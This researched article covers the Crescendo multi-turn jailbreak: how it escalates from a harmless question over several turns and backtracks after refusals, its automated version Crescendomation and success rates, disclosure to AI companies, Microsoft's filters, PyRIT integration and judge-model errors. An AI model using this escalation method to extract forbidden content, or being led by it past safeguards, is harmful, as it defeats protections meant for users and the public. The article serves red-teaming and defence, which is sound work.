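# How Ahmed Salem and coauthors' Crescendo jailbreak was received and what it influenced

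## The Crescendo paper and its disclosure to AI companies

Crescendo is a method of getting an AI chatbot to produce content it would normally refuse, by gradually escalating the conversation over several turns. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, three researchers at Microsoft, published it in April 2024, along with test results for Crescendomation, a program they wrote to automate the attack. Before publishing, they notified five AI companies, including Microsoft. Later researchers have compared new attacks with Crescendo.

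A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions. Many also add content filters, separate systems that check the model's input or output and can block it. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets the model to produce the forbidden content anyway. The results vary widely in seriousness. In an April 2024 post on its security blog, Microsoft gave a chatbot that talks like a pirate as a mild example and one that gives detailed instructions for a crime as a serious example.

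### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

A single-turn attack puts everything into one message. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a 2025 overview of red teaming (testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission), describes such attacks as simple to run and well suited to applications that keep no memory of a conversation. A multi-turn attack spreads the work over several exchanges and builds on the earlier messages between user and model. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) point out that defenders who know a single-turn trick can filter for it, because the suspicious text is in the message itself.

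Crescendo opens with a harmless question about the general subject of the attacker's goal. Each later message builds on the model's replies and asks for slightly more, usually reaching the goal in fewer than ten turns. The pattern shows only across the whole conversation, so a filter that checks each message separately finds nothing objectionable to block.

### Who did what

Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, described the discovery in a June 2024 episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks*. In early 2023 Microsoft had about two months to prepare a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's model GPT-4. To avoid a repeat of Tay, an earlier chatbot that Twitter users had quickly steered into racist remarks, Microsoft's AI red team looked for extra testers. Russinovich joined, and so did Eldan,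 of Microsoft Research. When they compared notes, they realised they had independently stumbled on the same way of gradually coaxing GPT-4. Over the following Christmas holidays Russinovich tried it by hand on the major models of the time and found all of them susceptible.

Salem, who worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center as of 2025, joined after that. By Russinovich's account, he investigated why the technique works, tested it and built Crescendomation. One experiment on why it works used Llama 2 70b, a Meta model whose internal probabilities are open to inspection. The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word of compliance when asked for a mildly profane paragraph. The probability was 99.9% after the full sequence of questions and 17.3% without the opening question. When they deleted the most influential sentence from the model's preceding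 reply, the probability still climbed to 100%, which suggests that the accumulated context produces the effect, rather than any one phrase. This evidence comes from one model and one rather tame subject, and a compliant first word is weaker evidence of a successful jailbreak than a harmful answer would be.

The paper also reports attacks run by hand on seven chat services and models, using ten tasks with at most four attempts at each task. Crescendo succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. In two of the successes, both on Google's Gemini, an output filter caught the result, and the authors confirmed the success by repeating the attack through a connection without the filter.

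### The main test

The results of manual attacks depend on the skill of the person typing, so the figures that other researchers cite come from Crescendomation, which automates the attack. Salem and his coauthors tested it against GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro on 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They ran each task ten times independently, for 500 attempts per target. They also used GPT-4 to write the attack messages and to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

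For comparison the authors tested four earlier methods. PAIR has one language model rewrite a prompt again and again until the target gives in. Many-Shot Jailbreak fills the prompt with a long run of examples of bad behaviour. Contextual Interaction Attack and Chain of Attack are both multi-turn. The results are a snapshot of models that were current in 2024:

| Method | GPT-4, average success | GPT-4, any success | Gemini-Pro, average success | Gemini-Pro, any success |
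|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The average success rate is the share of all attempts that worked, which was 281 of 500 on GPT-4 and 413 of 500 on Gemini-Pro. The any-success rate (the authors call it "binary") is the share of tasks on which at least one of the ten attempts worked. On GPT-4, this was 49 of 50 tasks.

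Repeated attempts explain the gap between the 56.2% average and the 98% any-success rate. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. That chance is 89% for an attack that works one time in five, and above 99.9% for one that works 56.2% of the time. The measured 98% is a little lower because tasks differ in difficulty, and all ten attempts failed on one of them. Uneven difficulty has a larger effect on PAIR's results. Its 40% average would give an any-success rate above 99% if the successes were spread evenly across tasks, but the actual rate is 76%, so PAIR must have done well on some tasks and failed every time on others.

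Repetition matters just as much with newer models. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Crescendo on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 using HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 10.7% of tasks with one attempt and on 40.9% with ten. Any-success matters more to someone who can retry for free, while the average better indicates how much the model resists.

Any-success is also the more sensitive of the two measures to judging errors, since one wrong verdict in ten attempts can turn a failed task into a successful one. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of failed attempts, about 18% of the tasks that never succeeded would be counted as successes. Russinovich and colleagues knew that GPT-4 was an imperfect judge and read the highest-scoring responses themselves. GPT-4's output also sometimes described a response as fulfilling the task but did not count it as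 a success because the content was unsafe, so they added a second round of judging to catch such cases. When they checked the results for Anthropic's Claude 3 by hand, on a separate set of tasks, they found at least three successes that the judge had missed.

A second test makes it less likely that the result depended on the choice of tasks. On 100 randomly chosen HarmBench tasks, again with GPT-4 as the target, Crescendomation had an average success rate of 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for Many-Shot Jailbreak. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Many-Shot Jailbreak. Salem and his coauthors then succeeded on the remaining nine tasks by hand.

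### The "29-61% higher" claim

According to the paper's abstract, Crescendomation outperformed its rivals on GPT-4 by 29-61%. Each percentage is the gap between Crescendomation's average success rate and a rival's, divided by Crescendomation's rate. For PAIR, the strongest rival by average success rate, the calculation is (56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2, or 29%. For Chain of Attack, the weakest, it is (56.2 − 22.0) / 56.2, or 61%. Readers could easily mistake these figures for differences in percentage points, or for gains measured from the rival's score, which is the usual meaning of "29% higher".

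In percentage points, the gaps range from 16 to 34. Measured relative to the rivals' scores, as is conventional, Crescendo did 41% better than PAIR and 155% better than Chain of Attack. The authors' calculation therefore doesn't exaggerate Crescendo's advantage, but it is hard to interpret. They used the same formula to get the 49-71% they report for Gemini-Pro.

The upper end of both ranges is less reliable because Salem and his coauthors did not run Chain of Attack ten times, as they did the other attacks. Its paired scores in the table are identical (22% and 22%, 24% and 24%) because each task got only one verdict. Without Chain of Attack, the range would be 29-37% on GPT-4 and 49-60% on Gemini-Pro. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions and found that the number of tries and the choice of judge were enough to change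 the ranking.

Crescendo's lead is even smaller on the any-success measure. Many-Shot Jailbreak reached 86% on GPT-4, six tasks behind Crescendo, and Contextual Interaction Attack reached 92% on Gemini-Pro, four tasks behind. Crescendo came first on both measures and both models, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure used. The 2024 rates also don't describe current models. Zhang and colleagues measured success on 25% of tasks with GPT-5, 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% with Gemini 3 Pro, though they used different tasks and different limits on the attacker.

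### Notice to the companies

Security researchers who find a weakness in someone else's product usually practice coordinated disclosure. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) describes this as sharing findings with the affected vendors, who get a chance to understand and address the problem before the details become public.

In their ethics statement, Russinovich and colleagues report that they disclosed the jailbreak to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft. They gave the companies three months' notice and supplied Crescendomation and examples of successful manual attacks. None of the five asked for a delay. One organisation, which they do not name, worked with them to improve its filters.

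The ethics statement dates the notices to three months before the paper's submission, but Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, an article for the online magazine of the computing association USENIX, date them to three months before publication. If publication means the first public version, the notices went out around the start of January 2024, almost as soon as Russinovich had finished the holiday testing. That would fit Microsoft's remark that its researchers shared their findings "quickly".

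Salem posted that first version to the preprint server arXiv on 2 April 2024 and revised it in September 2024 and on 26 February 2025. Russinovich and colleagues presented the paper in Seattle in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main academic conferences on computer security.

Almost everything known about how the companies reacted comes from Microsoft. It wrote in April 2024 that the vendors were aware of the attack's potential impact and were focusing on protecting their own platforms, and that it had updated the technology behind its Copilot assistants. None of the other four companies appears to have published an account of what it did after being notified. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's July 2024 paper on its next generation of models, comes closest. Meta's red team had tried an attack it called "gradually escalating violation", in which a conversation starts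 with a more or less benign request and works up to a seriously harmful answer. The attack clearly resembles Crescendo, but the description mentions neither Crescendo nor Microsoft, and testers who regularly work on multi-turn attacks could well have found it independently, as Russinovich and Eldan did.

It is also unclear what three months' notice could achieve. In June 2024, two months after the paper appeared, Russinovich said on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed" because it is inherent in the way current models generate text. He added that the models he had tried over the holidays were all still vulnerable to Crescendo. With ordinary software, the vendor can repair a fault and customers can install the repair before the fault is published, so publication does little harm. The notice was still useful because it gave the AI companies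 time to add filters and prepare for imitators, but by Russinovich's account it did not fix the vulnerability before the public learned of it.

### The argument over publishing

Russinovich and colleagues justify publishing the attack by pointing to a gap in how developers tested their models. They write that all the benchmarks of the time dealt with single-turn jailbreaks, so a model could score well and still be vulnerable to an attack spread over several messages. Testing for multi-turn attacks requires a program that adapts to the model's replies, rather than a fixed list of messages, because each message depends on the previous reply. They proposed Crescendomation both to measure how well models resist these attacks and to generate examples for training them to resist better.

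The history of the discovery supports them. Two testers at one company found the technique separately, using ordinary language, so someone else would probably have found it too. The harm is also limited in kind. Microsoft stressed that Crescendo defeats only a chatbot's content controls and does not threaten other users' privacy or the system's security.

These points justify publishing the idea better than they justify releasing the program. A person working by hand has to read every reply and think of the next message, while Crescendomation does this automatically, hundreds of times over. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code, warns that taking the engineering work out of known attacks may lower the barrier to misuse, because it makes them easier to reproduce and run at scale. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tests how well models hold out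 over long conversations, was more cautious than Russinovich and colleagues, who printed worked examples. Its author described the successful approaches in general terms and offered the full material to researchers on request, but did not publish the exact prompts, judging that they could help attackers without a matching benefit to research.

Two obstacles make Crescendomation harder to use, though neither would delay a determined user for long. It needs programmatic access to its target, and the attacking model sometimes refuses to take part because its developer has trained it to decline such work. The five companies already had the program, so its public release benefited smaller developers and academics who wanted to test models, as well as anyone who wanted to misuse them. Microsoft accepted that tradeoff when it added Crescendomation to PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for red teaming.

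## Microsoft's countermeasures and the press coverage

On 11 April 2024, nine days after the Crescendo paper first appeared, Microsoft described its defences on its security blog. To stop ordinary single-turn jailbreaks, it used a prompt filter that checked each incoming message and rejected any that showed harmful intent. It also used a system metaprompt, a set of instructions on how to behave that the operator gives the model before any conversation.

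### Why the existing filters failed

The prompt filter had nothing to reject in any single Crescendo message. Keyword searches didn't solve the problem, and the words that would give the attack away may never appear in the user's messages. Russinovich explained on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he would point to an item in the model's last answer instead of naming it. The model also gets no obvious cue to refuse, since each request asks for only slightly more than the model has already written.

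Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of this indirectness on Llama 2, using mild profanity. When they reworded the last request to name the swear word instead of referring to the model's own text, the probability of a compliant first word fell from 99.9% to below 1%. This is a single example, but it suggests that a filter has to check the model's replies as well as the user's messages, because the incriminating words may appear only in the replies.

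### The two added layers

Microsoft first added a multiturn prompt filter, which examines the whole conversation so far. Its engineers found that giving the existing detectors more of the conversation "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effect. That is plausible, since the detectors had failed for lack of context.

But Microsoft gave no success rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter stopped half the attacks or nearly all of them. It also didn't report how often the filter blocked innocent conversations. Without that number, even a large reduction would be hard to interpret, because a filter could stop every attack that starts from the history of weapons by blocking all discussion of the subject. In the same post, Microsoft did give figures for Spotlighting, its defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents. It said Spotlighting cut the success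 rate of these attacks from above 20% to a level too low to detect, while reducing the AI's performance only slightly.

The second addition, AI Watchdog, is a detection model trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft compared it to a sniffer dog at an airport. It checks both the user's input and the chatbot's output. Microsoft argued that because AI Watchdog is separate from the chatbot, malicious instructions to the chatbot do not influence it. Microsoft named Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service for its cloud customers, as an example of this approach.

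The Crescendo paper contains some evidence of what such a service can miss. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendomation's results through Azure's content filter, which scored them from 0 (normal text) to 7 (most severe). The highest score for GPT-4's firebomb instructions was 5, compared with 1 for its articles against vaccines and 0 for its blog posts arguing that climate change is a hoax. The filter rated text only for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it missed most misinformation. The researchers were using the filter to measure the attack's results, and Microsoft's own Copilot assistants may have had other protections, but the scores show how much an output filter depends on which kinds of harm its developers anticipated.

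The authors did not expect any other defense to be an easy fix. Developers could remove harmful text from the training data, but some would slip through, retraining is expensive, and misinformation is hard to remove cleanly. They could also train models on examples of Crescendo attacks. For existing models, they could use filters, though users can get around some of them simply by replacing letters with symbols.

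### Reduced, but not fixed

Later statements by the authors sound much less confident than Microsoft's post. They tested Crescendomation against two defences that other researchers had proposed, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Self-Reminder adds text to the user's prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly, and Goal Prioritization adds text telling it to put safety ahead of helpfulness. According to Russinovich and Salem, the defences lowered the success rate on some tasks, but Crescendomation still succeeded in many cases, especially when it had more turns or more chances to backtrack.

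Backtracking means deleting a question the model has refused and trying a different one. This removes the refusal from the conversation the model sees, so a reminder has to work afresh each time. An operator who logs the conversation would still have a record of the refusals. In a June 2024 post, Microsoft advised customers to keep such logs, although it didn't mention backtracking.

The Llama 2 experiment may explain why reminders help a little. As Russinovich and colleagues fed the model more of its own previous reply, sentence by sentence, the probability of compliance generally rose, except when they added a sentence acknowledging that the swear word was controversial. A reminder can apparently counter some of the effect of the accumulated context, but in that experiment the rest of the reply outweighed that sentence.

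Only two months after Microsoft announced its countermeasures, Russinovich said on the podcast that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed". In July 2025 he and Salem wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. That same month, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which Salem also coauthored, described both leading models and existing defences as still susceptible.

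Most of the apparent conflict arises because the April claim concerned Microsoft's products, with their filters, while Russinovich was talking about the models on the podcast. Microsoft made both points in its June 2024 post, which used Crescendo and the firebomb request as its example. It said that it had addressed "this particular problem" in its safety filters, but that AI models were still susceptible to it. A filter can catch many attacks on Copilot and leave the underlying model as vulnerable as before, so it is little help to another company that runs the same model without the filter.

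The July 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with the April post. AI Watchdog fits the exception for output filters because it checks what the chatbot generates. The multiturn prompt filter does not, because Microsoft presented it as an adapted input filter. Yet this was the measure that had "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effect. Russinovich and Salem may have meant only defences in the research literature, or only those that stop the attack rather than weaken it. If they meant the latter, Microsoft's filter achieved less than many readers of the April post probably assumed.

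### What was at stake

Microsoft said that Crescendo broke only content rules and did not threaten privacy or system security. In June 2024, Russinovich gave a very similar assurance about Skeleton Key, a different jailbreak that he had found. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) quotes him as writing that Skeleton Key did not give an attacker access to another user's data or control of the system.

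That reassurance fits a chatbot that only sends text back to the person who asked for it. In its June post, Microsoft called such a case an isolated incident, harmful but limited. It considered a jailbreak more serious if the system could then carry out automated actions or show the content to other people, and it listed unauthorised access to data among the possible consequences. By this reasoning, the severity of a Crescendo jailbreak depends on the product it is used against.

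### "The Price of Intelligence"

Salem and Russinovich later wrote a more general article, "The Price of Intelligence", with Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Yonatan Zunger. It appeared in the magazines *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*. The article discusses jailbreaks alongside two other weaknesses of language models, hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Russinovich also presented three "inherent risks" of language models at Microsoft's Ignite conference.

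On the podcast he had traced all three weaknesses to the way current models work. A model generates each piece of text according to probabilities that depend on everything already in the conversation. This dependence lets it follow a discussion, but Crescendo also exploits it. Safety training can make a harmful continuation less likely, but it rarely makes one impossible, and attackers can keep trying. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

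This is a good argument that jailbreaks will never disappear entirely from models of this kind, but it doesn't show how rare they could become. If only one attempt in ten million succeeded, few people would still call the problem unfixed. Crescendo's results don't settle the question either, because they show that the models of 2024 were easy to jailbreak, and later ones may be less so. Microsoft reported that feedback from its red team had made its Phi-3 model more resilient. Hallucination is similar. In *Mr. Brokebot*, a set of slides that summarises the article, crouch (2025) lists it as an inherent characteristic of language models but adds that larger models tend to hallucinate less.

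The summary in Communications of the ACM calls the three vulnerabilities a "significant but surmountable challenge" to the widespread adoption of language models. This is compatible with "can't be fixed", because it means that the obstacle to adoption can be overcome, even if the vulnerabilities remain. Russinovich compared a language model to a sharp, eager and very junior employee whom a senior colleague could talk into breaking company policy. A sensible company would still hire that person, but would not let them approve a million-dollar purchase. Microsoft likewise advised its customers to assume that any model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage that would follow.

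### Press and trade coverage

The 2024 coverage came mostly from the security trade press, and most of it restated what Microsoft had published. The fullest news report was SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, which came out the week after Microsoft's post. It combined the post with details from the paper and added some background, such as a report on cybercriminals trading jailbreak prompts. It quoted no outside researcher and none of the other four companies that Microsoft's researchers had notified. Slashdot, a technology news forum, picked up the article. Dicker Data, a technology reseller, reposted Microsoft's text.

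SC Media wrote that some versions of the attack had a 100% success rate, such as using Crescendomation to get GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Llama 2 70b to produce election misinformation and profanity-laced rants. Russinovich and colleagues had described the results for those two tasks, and for two others, as "almost perfect". They reported that all the models consistently reached 100% on only one task, which was to write an article from the perspective of someone in denial about the effects of self-harm.

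Crescendomation did much worse on other tasks. It succeeded in about 30% of its attempts to get a toxin recipe from GPT-3.5, and it never got Llama 2 to write a white nationalist manifesto. SC Media's 100% figure was therefore nearly right for the tasks it named, and SC Media did say "some versions", but readers who remembered only the figure would have overestimated how well the attack worked.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, included Crescendo in its threat roundup for April 2024. Its summary of the paper said, a little loosely, that the attack "often" reached 100% success. Cisco also noted that researchers and ordinary users had been escalating their requests gradually since language models first appeared, whereas Microsoft had called its discovery novel. The two claims are compatible, because Microsoft's researchers contributed a systematic description, an automated version and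 measurements of what users had been doing informally. Cisco thought that sequential analysis and output filtering were likely to be the most reliable defences. Sequential analysis amounts to Microsoft's multiturn filter, and output filtering is the only defence that Russinovich and Salem still recognised in 2025.

The podcast episode of 19 June 2024 added the most new information, including the story of the discovery. However, it was Microsoft's own programme, with a Microsoft host interviewing a Microsoft executive. Russinovich also spoke about AI security in May at Build, the company's developer conference. CSO Online, a trade site for security managers, published a first-hand report of the talk, which covered much more than jailbreaks. In *Inside AI Security with Mark Russinovich*, kurtsh (2024) advertised the recording as an introduction to threats such as backdoors, poisoned training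 data and prompt injection, and did not mention Crescendo.

Large general news organisations seem to have given Crescendo little or no coverage in 2024. Skeleton Key, which Microsoft published on 26 June, received somewhat more. Security Boulevard covered it, as did ITPro in *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* and the popular technology site Futurism in Tangermann's *One Key to Rule Them All*. These reports also started from a Microsoft post. Skeleton Key may have been easier to write about, since it consists of asking a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing, whereas explaining Crescendo requires describing a whole conversation.

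## Crescendo as a test in red-teaming tools

Russinovich and Salem publicly released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), Microsoft's toolkit for security professionals and machine learning engineers who test AI systems. Microsoft had published PyRIT in February 2024, some weeks before the Crescendo paper.

Microsoft's red team started PyRIT in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. Testing a chatbot by hand is slow because the same message can produce different replies, so testers have to repeat each approach for every kind of harm. In one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft still presented PyRIT as an aid to manual testing, with the software finding areas where a system looks weak and an expert investigating them.

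PyRIT could run multi-turn conversations from its release, so Crescendo gave it a specific strategy rather than a new ability. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) reported in *PyRIT* that Microsoft's red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilot products and the Phi-3 models. That total covers every kind of PyRIT test, and Crescendo was one of several built-in attacks.

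People outside Microsoft use PyRIT too. Its page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, lists connections to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The consultancy Rubinlake reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to 30 September 2026 on its page *PyRIT Assess*. Automated reinstalls inflate such counts, and a download doesn't show which attacks anyone ran.

### From research program to standard component

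PyRIT added Crescendo in two steps, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*. Version 0.3.0 included a "Crescendo-style attack", which relied on written instructions to the attacking model, and a matching scorer. Version 0.4.0, from August 2024, added a dedicated Crescendo Orchestrator. PyRIT used the term "orchestrator" for the part that runs an attack and passes messages between the models.

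Different contributors had written PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, so their interfaces were inconsistent. Lundeen (2024), one of PyRIT's engineers, wrote that Crescendo and PAIR used different names for the limit on conversation length. Crescendo also returned a score, while the others mostly returned a conversation. By December 2024 the team had given Crescendo, PAIR and two other attacks a common interface, so testers could usually swap one for another. This also makes fair comparisons easier, because a tester can keep the target, the judge and the number of turns the same.

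Crescendo has remained in the toolkit through several later reorganisations. In June 2026, the *Multi-Turn Attacks* page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation listed it as one of six standard multi-turn attacks.

A tester running Crescendo supplies the target system, a description of the forbidden result, a second model to write the messages, and limits on the attack's length. According to Microsoft's *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, the program checks each reply for a refusal, backtracks if it finds one, and otherwise checks whether the attack has reached its goal. The tester gets a verdict, the judge's written reason for it, the number of turns and the full conversation. PyRIT can also show the abandoned branches, which include what the target refused.

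Two implementations of Crescendo can produce different results on the same tasks. *AJAR* (2026), which introduces a rival testing framework, compared its own version with PyRIT's on 200 harmful requests, with the same limit on turns. AJAR's version succeeded on 91.0% of the requests and PyRIT's on 87.5%. Both succeeded on 160 requests, AJAR's alone on 22 and PyRIT's alone on 15.

The paper treats this as evidence that AJAR reproduces Crescendo more effectively, but a lead this small could be due to chance. If the two programs were equally good, the 37 requests on which they disagreed would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 15 about a third of the time. A difference of three or four percentage points between two Crescendo results on a test of this size is therefore only weak evidence of a real difference.

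### Microsoft's commercial product

The AI Red Teaming Agent packages PyRIT's attacks as a paid service for companies that build AI products on Microsoft's cloud. It applies attack techniques to harmful requests, sends them to a system, scores the replies and produces a report. In April 2025, Microsoft announced a public preview in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025), with techniques sorted into easy, moderate and difficult, all intended to achieve "single turn attack success". In July, Microsoft's instructions for running scans still listed support for only single-turn, text-only interactions. The product therefore launched without Crescendo, although PyRIT had included a component for it since August 2024.

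That changed in November 2025, when Microsoft (2025) extended the service to AI agents, which can use software tools and take actions as well as write text, and advertised more than 20 attack strategies. Slides for a lab at Microsoft's Ignite conference, posted on Speaker Deck, promoted the range of techniques as "including Crescendo!"

By December, Microsoft's documentation listed "Multi turn" and "Crescendo" as separate strategies. But it described two of the new tests for agents as single-turn and English-only. One checks whether an agent leaks sensitive data, and the other whether it takes prohibited actions.

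Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether the second test is limited to a single turn. Sample code in the November announcement requested several turns for a run based on a policy of prohibited actions, and so does the sample code in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, a newer page that was current in May 2026. The single-turn limit may have been out of date, or it may have applied to only part of the test. The newer page's sample uses other attack strategies, so it doesn't show whether customers can run Crescendo against an agent's actions as well as its words.

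### Other tools and published guidance

At least two other vendors have built Crescendo into their products by name. NeuralTrust sells a Crescendo Probe that automates the same gradual escalation and backtracking. The company suggests using the resulting conversations for both safety training and testing, as Russinovich and colleagues had proposed for Crescendomation.

NeuralTrust's version differs from the paper's test in length. A newer page, NeuralTrust's *Crescendo Attack*, gives a typical length of 5 to 15 turns, whereas Russinovich and colleagues capped automated conversations at ten. The second tool, HiveTraceRed, also lets testers choose the models. The example in HiveTrace's *Crescendo Attack* uses a Google model to attack one from the Russian company Yandex, with an OpenAI model as evaluator. "Crescendo" success rates from two products can therefore come from quite different tests.

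Some tools offer Crescendo only indirectly. BlackIce, which the software company Databricks released in January 2026, includes it through PyRIT, which it bundles with 13 other security tools. Other tools may support multi-turn testing without using Crescendo, so a vendor's promise of multi-turn testing doesn't show that its product runs Crescendo. PyRIT itself also has a general attack in which the attacking model decides what to send, and another that sends a fixed series of messages.

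Guidance for security teams also names Crescendo. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), part of a joint initiative with the OWASP AI Exchange, recommends Crescendo for testing whether an attacker can gradually change an agent's goal. OWASP is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The evaluation refers to Crescendo as a PyRIT component, which is narrower recognition than its own entry in a standard list of threats.

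MITRE ATLAS classifies the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, while PyRIT carries them out, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains. ATLAS has a general category for jailbreaks, under which a tester could record a successful Crescendo attack. Microsoft relates its AI Red Teaming Agent to the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as a way to identify and measure risks before managing them, but this does not mean that NIST endorses any particular attack.

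### An outside evaluation of PyRIT

In an assessment published in June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance judged PyRIT favourably for testing what models write. It rated PyRIT's multi-turn attacks as ready for production use and praised its detailed logs. It also rated Crescendo highly effective at testing for goal manipulation, but the reason it gave, "gradual objective shifting", describes how the attack works, and a measured success rate would have been stronger evidence.

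The main weakness was in testing agents. PyRIT checks an agent's written replies but cannot, without extra software, detect which tools the agent used or whether its internal state changed. If a Crescendo conversation tried to make an agent delete a file, PyRIT could miss the deletion if the agent's reply looked harmless, or record a success if the agent falsely claimed to have deleted the file. Microsoft's commercial service checks the output of an agent's tools, but its documentation for those checks is unclear about multi-turn attacks.

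PyRIT also requires considerable expertise. The Cloud Security Alliance found it hard for beginners to learn, with few ready-made scenarios and no automatic report generation. Testers have to find an attacking model that won't refuse the task and a judge that gives sensible verdicts, and both vary in quality. A poor result may therefore reflect the tester's choices more than the target's defences, even though PyRIT automates the conversation.

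### How judge models distort success rates

PyRIT's first scorers looked for particular text, such as the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. PyRIT developer Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, explains that the team later used language models as judges, which could assess more complicated replies. But these judges rated some harmless or off-topic replies as harmful because they sounded dangerous, and some harmful ones as safe because they contained disclaimers and polite language.

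Russinovich and colleagues added their second judge to catch successful attacks that had been missed, so it offered less protection against counting failed attacks as successes. Bullwinkel and colleagues later gave PyRIT's judge written criteria for success and still found that its verdicts did not always match their definition. They carried out the attacks by hand for five conversations that they wanted to examine closely.

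Multi-turn attacks give a judge more chances to make a false positive, that is, to count a failed attack as a success. In PyRIT, the judge assesses the replies as the conversation proceeds, and a positive verdict ends the attack. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of harmless replies and its errors were independent, it would record a success in about 40% of harmless ten-reply conversations. A missed success does less damage, since the attack continues and the judge may recognise a later one.

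False positives matter most when the target is hard to jailbreak. Suppose that, over whole conversations, a judge recognises 95% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If half the attacks really succeed, the errors cancel out and the reported rate is 50%. If only 2% succeed, the reported rate is 6.8% (0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 5%), more than three times the true rate, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes are false. A judge that was good enough for the models of 2024 can therefore greatly overstate the success rate against a much more resistant model.

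To measure these errors, Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months grading several hundred examples by hand, and PyRIT users can now compare a judge's verdicts with theirs. In its guide to the results, Microsoft cautions that accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human ones, can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 2% of attacks succeeded, a judge that marked every attack as a failure would be 98% accurate. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, is more informative in such cases, but it also falls as real successes become rarer, so the precision measured on Microsoft's examples may not hold for a well-defended product.

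Another check is to use several judges. Zhang and colleagues compared the success rates of five multi-turn attacks under each attack's own judge with the rates when three judges had to agree. The rates fell most for Chain of Attack and FITD, which both used lenient yes-or-no judges. Crescendo's rate was more stable, so lenient judging probably explains less of its success than of theirs. Agreement among judges doesn't prove that an attack worked, because three language models can all make the same mistake.

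Reported success rates also depend on what the tester counted. Russinovich and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the judge accepted at least one reply in the conversation. Microsoft's commercial service divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of attacks. The result is closer to the Crescendo paper's average success rate than to its any-success rate, and it is not comparable with any-success rates because those rise with the number of attempts.

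In its documentation for the service, Microsoft warns that false positives are always possible and advises customers to review the results before acting on them. This takes little work for a resistant system, since a reported success rate of 6.8% on 500 attacks means reading 34 conversations. To estimate how many successes the judge missed, a tester must also read a sample of the reported failures.

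## Later research on multi-turn attacks and defences

Crescendo was one of several multi-turn attacks of its time. In their paper, Russinovich and colleagues cite Contextual Interaction Attack, Chain of Attack and a Chinese benchmark of two-turn attacks. Chain of Attack appeared in May 2024, a month after the first version of the Crescendo paper, so Russinovich and colleagues presumably added the comparison between the two in a later revision. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, link gradual escalation to a 1966 psychology paper on the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

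The way Crescendo writes its messages is a better case for its originality. Zhang and colleagues broke five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts. Three of the attacks, including Chain of Attack, plan their messages before the conversation starts. Crescendo and X-Teaming, an attack from 2025, write each message after seeing the target's last reply. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when the researchers replaced its message writer with those of other attacks. The message writer also mattered more than how the attacks handled refusals and retries. Contextual Interaction Attack was not among the five, so the comparison can't show that Crescendo was the first to write messages this way.

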